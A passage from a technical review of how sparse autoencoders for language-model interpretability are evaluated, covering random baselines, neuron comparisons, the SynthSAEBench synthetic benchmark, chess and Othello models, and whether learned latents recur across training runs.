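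Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has practically no chance of lying within the region that any latent can reach. The latents therefore cannot match the feature exactly, but they may still have learned something about it. For example, a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance, though it would count as a failure in the synthetic test.

The reconstruction results suggest that this freedom to move matters a great deal. With uniformly random starting directions, the variance explained was 0.43 for a frozen decoder, 0.79 for a loosely held one and 0.85 for a fully trained one. Allowing a turn of 37 degrees therefore closed 84% of the gap. Tighter limits reduced the benefit:

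| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Variance explained | Classifier accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They suggest that much of an SAE's performance may come from small adjustments to random directions rather than from discovering new ones. But small adjustments to tens of thousands of directions can encode a lot about the data.

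The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the editing score hardly distinguishes latents that could match a feature closely from latents that could not. At a limit of 0.95, no latent could have a similarity above about 0.4 with a typical feature, yet the editing score was only 0.04 lower than with full training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

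### Randomizing the language model instead

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fully trained their SAEs but randomized the language model. If a score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing.

The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random models had their original weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so even repeated words had different inputs each time. The main experiments used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents.

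On Pythia-6.9B, automatic descriptions predicted the latents of the random models about as well as those of the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The gap in description scores between trained and random models was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M. Variance explained was broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

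These results make sense because text is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most positions, and a random network does not erase the differences between words. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sparse sum with the same code and different directions. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe accurately.

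Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct its output almost as sparsely as they could when the input was a sparse sum of features. This result weakens Deng and colleagues' comparison of BERT activations with Gaussian data. Activations from a randomly initialized BERT would have been a better control for the later layers.

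One measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each distinct token t, converted the totals into shares $p_t$ and computed their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to ten words has an entropy of 2.3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth as latents became less tied to particular words. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy alone does not make a latent meaningful, since the control scored high throughout.

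The result may not hold for every kind of model. Earlier researchers found that description scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In models trained on chess games, SAEs found much more meaningful structure than in random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input.

### Neurons as a baseline

The neurons (hidden units) in a trained model's MLP layers are a ready-made alternative to SAE latents. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, much as an SAE latent adds its decoder direction to a reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Work from 2026 suggests that earlier comparisons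 made neurons look worse than they are.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. Neurons have a special status because the layer applies its nonlinearity to each one separately. The layer then multiplies the results by a matrix, which mixes them, so the output coordinates lack that status.

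One study compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of units that could make verbs agree with their subjects. It replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Using neurons instead of output coordinates made the sets about 100 times smaller. Better estimates of each unit's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. However, the study tested only one narrow grammatical task, and the better estimates helped neurons much more than they helped SAE latents.

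In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more broadly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted whether a neuron would respond to a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.

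In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay also from Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

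Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are also useful in practice. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how sparse neurons are. Across 23 open models, the post measures how many neurons a model needs per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% compared with 37.9% in the smallest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, or about 4,600 for each of the largest model's 62 layers. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, some neurons are always in use, and their sparsity figure leaves these out.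 With them included, the share kept is about 18% instead of 7.8%.

### What a baseline must share with the SAE

A fair comparison uses the same activations, texts, tools and number of units to choose from for the baseline and the SAE, at equal sparsity or equal damage to the model. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen baselines alongside every new type of SAE with the same data and settings, repeating the training several times, and reporting the difference between the SAE and the baseline separately for each score.

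The number of units matters because single-latent tests pick the best one. If the accuracies of random latents were spread around 50% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the best of 1,000 would have an accuracy of about 63%, and the best of 73,728 about 67%. A layer usually has far fewer neurons than a wide SAE has latents, so comparing the best of each favors the SAE.

Matching sparsity is harder because nearly all neurons have a non-zero activation on every token, so their L0 is not very informative. Researchers can instead keep only the strongest neurons and compare them with an SAE that raises the model's loss by the same amount. Even then, the 4,600 neurons kept per layer in Gemma 3 are not directly comparable with an SAE's L0 of 100, because the neuron test removes activations in every layer at once, whereas researchers usually splice in one SAE at a time.

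The tools used to write descriptions can also determine which ones score higher. The neuron descriptions, which reached 95% accuracy, came from agents that could run experiments. The SAE latent descriptions, which reached 90%, came from a small language model that saw at most 15 example texts. The gap therefore does not show that the neurons are easier to describe than the latents.

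## SynthSAEBench: larger synthetic data with realistic structure

The 3,200 features in Korznikov and colleagues' test were active independently of one another. Real concepts are not independent, because anything about dogs is also about animals, and some subjects tend to come up together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs on data with such relationships. It consists of 16,384 known features and a program that generates activations from them. Most earlier synthetic tests were small and specific to one paper, which made their results hard to compare. Benchmarks on language models are often too noisy to reveal small improvements. SynthSAEBench is less noisy, and its main scores, F1 and MCC, typically had a standard deviation below 0.005 between training runs.

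### Generating one activation

The program first decides which features are active. For each feature i, it draws a number $g_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the feature becomes active if the number exceeds a threshold:

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > \tau_i], \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the intended share of samples in which the feature is active. For a share of 20%, the threshold is 0.84, because a draw exceeds 0.84 one time in five. Correlations between the draws change how often features occur together, but not how often each one is active. Two features that are each active half the time are both active in a quarter of samples if their draws are independent, and in a third if the correlation is 0.5.

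Each active feature then gets a random strength:

$$c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i)$$

where ε is another standard normal draw. Many of the features form trees of parents and children, to which the program applies three rules in turn:

- A child is active only if its parent is.
- Siblings exclude each other, so if several are active, the program keeps one at random.
- The program multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength.

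Finally, it adds up the unit-length feature directions $d_i$, weighted by their strengths, and a constant bias:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

The first two rules would make children rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial rates in advance. For a child i whose parent has rate $p_P$, it uses

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i}{p_P}\left(1 + \sum_{j \ne i}\frac{p_j}{p_P}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the siblings.

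Suppose the features are "animal", its children "dog" and "bird", and an unrelated feature, "question". The intended rates are 40% for "animal", 10% for each child and 20% for "question". The initial rate for each child is then 0.25 × 1.25, or about 31%, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.49. One sample might look like this:

| Feature | Draw | Threshold | Strength before the rules | Final strength |
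|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.49 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Bird | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Question | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

"Question" misses its threshold. "Dog" and "bird" both pass theirs, and the random choice happens to favour "dog". The strength of "animal" is 1.2 times its mean of 5, so the strength of "dog" rises from 4.5 to 5.4. If "animal" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has (0, 1) and the bias is (0.3, 0.4), the activation is

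$$a = 6\,(1, 0) + 5.4\,(0, 1) + (0.3, 0.4) = (6.3, 5.8)$$

The SAE receives only the last pair of numbers. The correction for the rules is approximate, so with independent draws, "dog" would be active in 10.5% of samples instead of 10%.

### The standard configuration

The standard dataset has 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features per sample. The intended firing rates follow a Zipf-like law, so a few features are common and most are rare. The rates fall roughly with the square root of a feature's rank, from 0.4 to 0.0005. The dataset arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The other 5,504 features stand alone. Activations have an average length of 28, similar to those in one layer of Pythia-160M.

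Under the standard settings, the random correlation between a typical pair of draws is only about 0.05, so most of the dependence between features comes from the trees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 features active on average. An SAE that learned exactly these features would have perfect recovery scores, but having fewer latents than features encourages hedging, in which latents mix in features that have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider hedging a problem that better SAEs should solve, not a flaw that makes the test unfair.

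### Scoring directions and activity

To compute the MCC, an algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible. With L latents $w_j$ and N features,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Take two perpendicular features and two latents with these absolute similarities:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
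|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Latent 1 is the nearest latent to both features, so the mean recovery score is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The MCC matches features to latents one-to-one, so only one feature can be paired with latent 1. The average is 0.55 if that is feature 1, since feature 2 is left with 0.3, and 0.6 if it is feature 2, since both features then get 0.6. The MCC is the higher average, 0.6.

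Uniqueness is lower when several latents duplicate the same feature. To compute it, match each latent to its nearest feature, then divide the number of distinct features matched by the number of latents. In the example, both latents are nearest to feature 1, so uniqueness is 0.5.

The remaining scores treat each latent as a detector of its nearest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is really active, recall is the share of the feature's activations that the latent catches, and F1 combines the two:

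$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature is active in 100 samples, its latent is active in 120, and both are active in 90, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark averages each score over all latents. Two latents can share a nearest feature, so duplicates can have a high F1, and only uniqueness and the MCC penalize them.

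A latent can also have the right direction but be active at the wrong times, and the MCC would still count it as a success. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used synthetic data to count features that matched a latent's decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but whose matching latent was never active when the feature was present. These made up 9% of the matched features in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

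### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, with five runs per setting:

| SAE | F1, L0 of 20 | F1, L0 of 25 | MCC, L0 of 20 | MCC, L0 of 25 | Uniqueness, L0 of 25 | Variance explained, L0 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 79% |
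| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 84% |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 77% |

At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC but the second-worst reconstruction, ahead of only the L1 SAEs. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. At an L0 of 20, the Matryoshka SAEs no longer had the best MCC, apparently because many of their latents were dead.

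After each step, what Matching Pursuit has left to fit includes interference between features that overlap by chance, and it can reconstruct this interference without learning any of the features. To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. This is possible because, by a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions typically removes about 1% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 1,536 dimensions but about 5% in 256 dimensions, and the SAE can repeat the step 25 times.

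Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, because latents caught more occurrences of their features but also produced more false alarms. BatchTopK's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73 as L0 rose from 20 to 25, though 25 is roughly the true L0 of the 4,096 most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this drop to feature absorption. If a parent feature's latent stays off whenever a child's latent is on, the SAE needs fewer active latents than there are active features, and the extra ones are likely to be wrong. The MCC hardly changed. In an audit using the same dataset, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also found that the MCC stays high at high L0 while F1 declines. The best L0 therefore depends on whether the goal is accurate feature directions or accurate feature detection.

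Even the best SAE F1 was well below that of supervised linear classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression classifier, or probe, for each of the 4,096 most common features, using samples labelled with the features' true activity. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968, so a linear probe can find nearly every occurrence of these features. The comparison favours the probes because they had labels and a detection threshold tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero.

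SAEs can nearly close that gap without labels. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how the AI model Claude, working largely on its own, raised F1 on the benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with more active latents and gradually reduce their number. But one participant in the post's comments suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimizing for this synthetic dataset, and plans to test the changes on variants of it.

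In other variations of the data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE can learn a feature's direction well but still be poor at detecting when the feature is active. When the strengths of active features varied more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. Strong activations made the directions easier to find, but weak ones were hard to distinguish from interference. The plain L1 SAE had the best MCC in this setting, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. Stronger correlations between features generally raised variance explained and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs merge features that occur together.

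### What failure on easy data implies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are single directions by construction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a method that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Since every SAE they trained fell short, they conclude that SAEs' problems don't come only from a wrong assumption about features. They also note that several results match those on language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite mediocre reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly on it despite good reconstruction, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform alike. This agreement makes the data more credible, but these patterns were already known when they designed the benchmark.

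The lower-bound argument also assumes the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap. In the standard dataset, a feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But they also calculate that even ten trillion random features would overlap less than 0.1 on this measure in 6,000 dimensions. A method that performs poorly on this dataset because of interference might therefore do better on a large model.

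The ranking of methods may also depend on the data's design. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, and the features outside the trees are the rarest. The 128 tree roots are the most common features, and the smallest nested dictionary in the Matryoshka SAEs also had 128 latents. This setup suits a method designed to learn general features first. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead with deeper trees, but none of the variations removed the trees altogether. In the 100-dimensional test with independent features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost nothing.

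Comparisons between studies also need care. The MCC averages the similarities of matched pairs, whereas Korznikov and colleagues counted the features that had at least one latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also gave their SAEs as many latents as there were features, while the SynthSAEBench SAEs had a quarter as many. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that recovery percentages based on different data and matching rules are not on a common scale.

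The dataset also leaves out features that are not single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours lie on smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. SAEs often covered a curve with many latents that each responded to one stretch of it. A curved feature has no single correct direction for the MCC to compare a latent with.

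Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built synthetic data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, such as circles and helices, in 128 dimensions, with four active per sample. They scored each method by how much of the variation in a feature's contribution the best-matching unit could reproduce. A plain SAE scored only 0.36 on average, partly because a single latent can only reproduce a straight line. Grouping its latents after training raised this to as much as 0.65, or 0.59 when features were correlated. Autoencoders that switch whole blocks of three directions on or off scored 0.77 whether or not features were correlated.

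### Chess and Othello models

Researchers can avoid inventing activations by using a network trained on a subject whose state is known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers with 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier researchers had shown that linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model, using the residual stream after the sixth layer.

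They tested whether the SAEs had latents for properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties in chess. The first measure, coverage, asks whether a single latent detects each property. A latent counts as active if its value $f_i$ exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. For a set G of properties g,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(i, t;\, g)$$

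The second measure, board reconstruction, allows several latents to jointly identify a property. On 1,000 games, the researchers found all the latents that were at least 95% precise for each property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was active, and computed the F1 score for each board.

The measures differ for latents that respond to combinations. Suppose a latent is active only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, which is the case in 30% of the positions with that pawn. As a detector of the pawn it has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46. If three such latents together catch 80% of the positions, they predict the pawn with an F1 of 0.89. A dictionary like this has low coverage but good board reconstruction, and the best SAEs showed this pattern:

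| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike the description scores that Heap and colleagues tested, both measures clearly separate trained from random models. They also revealed differences that the standard scores missed. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored no better than those with 4,096 on loss recovered and L0, but had higher coverage and better board reconstruction.

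The probes serve as a control as well as a target. For pins and forks, two tactical situations in chess, the best SAE coverage was only 0.33 and 0.38. But the probes reached only 0.67 and 0.68, so the model may not represent these situations as directions at all, and the low coverage is only partly due to the SAEs.

High scores can also mislead, because most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game and the move number alone is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when Karvonen and colleagues counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they didn't. They excluded those squares from the main results. Some other properties had the same problem. A probe for castling rights, which players lose as the game goes on, had an F1 of 0.89 even in the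 random model.

Models trained on board games provide real learned activations, but unlike in SynthSAEBench, not all the features are known. As with Gao and colleagues' probe loss, researchers choose which properties to test, so an SAE gets no credit for finding others that the model uses. Researchers also choose the reconstruction rule, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that another rule could change the results qualitatively.

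The two kinds of test give different results for Matryoshka SAEs. On the chess and Othello models, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant advantage over ReLU, Gated or TopK SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse at an L0 above about 150. One possible reason is that pieces on squares don't form a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, whereas the features in SynthSAEBench do.

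Researchers still use labelled board properties to choose SAEs for chess models. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that imitates human players of different strengths. During SAE training, the study tracked how well the best latent for each of 93 chess concepts performed. It kept the version of each SAE with the highest combined score, because low reconstruction error would not have shown whether the latents captured anything about chess.

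## Whether the same latents appear when training is repeated

Researchers can compute recovery scores such as the MCC only when they know the true features. For an ordinary language model, they can instead train an SAE twice and check whether the same latents appear both times. If latents correspond to real structure in the model, they shouldn't depend much on the SAE's random initial weights.

Many latents depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

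Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had earlier described their training runs as robust to the seed in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies reporting over 90% agreement on GPT-2 used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, which agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Widening the dictionary or activating more latents at once lowered agreement, and training longer raised it.

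### What counts as the same latent

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so researchers comparing two SAEs first have to pair up their latents. They can pair each latent with the nearest one in the other SAE, or match the latents one to one, as for the MCC. Paulo and Belrose match them one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching.

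Nearest matching and one-to-one matching gave Paulo and Belrose almost the same share. The threshold matters far more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, one trained on 50 million activations and the other on 500 million:

| Criterion | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Same partner by encoder and decoder | 85% |
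| Same partner, both similarities at least 0.3 | 73% |
| Same partner, both similarities at least 0.5 | 49% |
| Same partner, both similarities at least 0.7 | 18% |

Leaving out the encoder also makes agreement look higher. Delisle and Tan's sharing rate, for example, compares only decoder directions.

Some evidence supports a threshold near 0.7. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) matched the latents of two Pythia-160M SAEs and had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the automatic descriptions of each pair were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent would have a similarity of about 0.14. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but the two latents may still respond to different things.

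### Reconstruction converges before the latents do

Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, agreement with the 500-million SAE was:

| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
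|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner than the latents did. BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 recovered 97.9% of the loss after 5 million activations, 98.5% after 25 million and 98.7% after 500 million. Delta loss was about 60% higher after 5 million activations than after 500 million, but only about 15% higher after 25 million. At 25 million, more than four fifths of the latents still had no strict match under Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

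Ghosh and colleagues don't report how well two SAEs trained on 500 million activations agree with each other. If two such runs shared only 35% of their latents, 29% agreement would be close to the most that could be expected. The effect of more data is also hard to separate from the effect of longer training. The paper says that the number of training steps was fixed, but also that each selected activation was used only once. At the batch size of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. If the small-data SAEs trained for fewer steps, some of their low agreement may come from stopping early.

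### When two runs should agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will approach the same dictionary as the total amount of data grows. The proof needs four conditions:

- Both SAEs have the same architecture, preprocessing and training objective.
- For every possible setting of the weights, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over all activations the model could produce.
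- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss achievable on its sample.
- All solutions with the lowest possible loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

The first three conditions bring both SAEs close to the lowest possible loss, and the fourth ensures that only one dictionary achieves that loss. The theorem describes the limit, so it does not give the number of tokens needed, and poor agreement at 5 million tokens does not refute any of the conditions.

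Paulo and Belrose's experiment is more informative about why latents differ between runs. They trained their SAEs on identical data, so differences between samples cannot explain the disagreement. Either training converged to different local optima, or several dictionaries fit the data about equally well.

The theorem also explains why a consistent choice of partner is weaker evidence than high similarity. One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, however dissimilar. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.45 and 0.10 with latents B1 and B2 in the other run, and A2 has similarities of 0.05 and 0.40. The matching clearly pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and matching by encoder directions may well produce the same pairs. But the directions in each pair are more than 60 degrees apart.

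Latents in the 5-million BatchTopK SAE for Gemma had an average decoder similarity of only 0.45 with their matched partners, even though two thirds of those partners were consistent. In one pair of ReLU latents with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

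Shared initial weights may explain some of the consistent partners. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance among at least 16,384 latents. The SAEs therefore probably started from the same random weights. One of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2, so its latents may have nothing in common except their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn that using one seed for all the Gemma Scope SAEs may have inflated the similarity that other researchers found between neighbouring layers.

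### An arbitrary decomposition or a free choice of basis

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs give a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The latents that fail to recur are not simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

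Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest instead that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. Suppose part of an activation can lie anywhere in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly with at most two active latents. But the nearest latents in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

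One study trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how many of the other runs contained a close match for each latent. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable latents did much more damage to reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were also active less often, and their descriptions more often referred to fragments of words.

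The unstable latents rarely recurred from one run to another, but they covered nearly the same space each time. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

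The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. The unstable latents effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably anyway. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared whole sets of latents instead of individual ones. Two SAEs for Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376 at the same layer, on a scale where identical SAEs would score 1. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that a free choice of basis may not explain every unstable latent.

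As a control, they trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Few latents were stable, but automatic descriptions could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had also found. This result is a stronger reason to measure agreement between training runs.

More training helped only up to a point. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents in the main setup remained unstable. The type of SAE mattered more:

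| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In this table, the SAEs that reconstruct better are less stable, but researchers can avoid the tradeoff by training several SAEs and combining their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

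### A growing set of common features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the changing latents are compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, and that an SAE too small to represent all of them learns the most common ones. A larger SAE keeps these and adds rarer ones.

They argue that merging features saves space only as long as the features occur together. If someone always saw a tree beside a sidewalk, one word for the combination would be enough. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, they would need a second word that cancelled the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would also make a vocabulary of two, and would describe the lone tree with one word instead of two.

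Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the i-th most common feature is active. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers this feature if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant C. The sum is the average number of active features that are too rare to be among the m most common. The proof requires the right number of active latents, an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and no two features that always occur together. A second version covers parent and child features.

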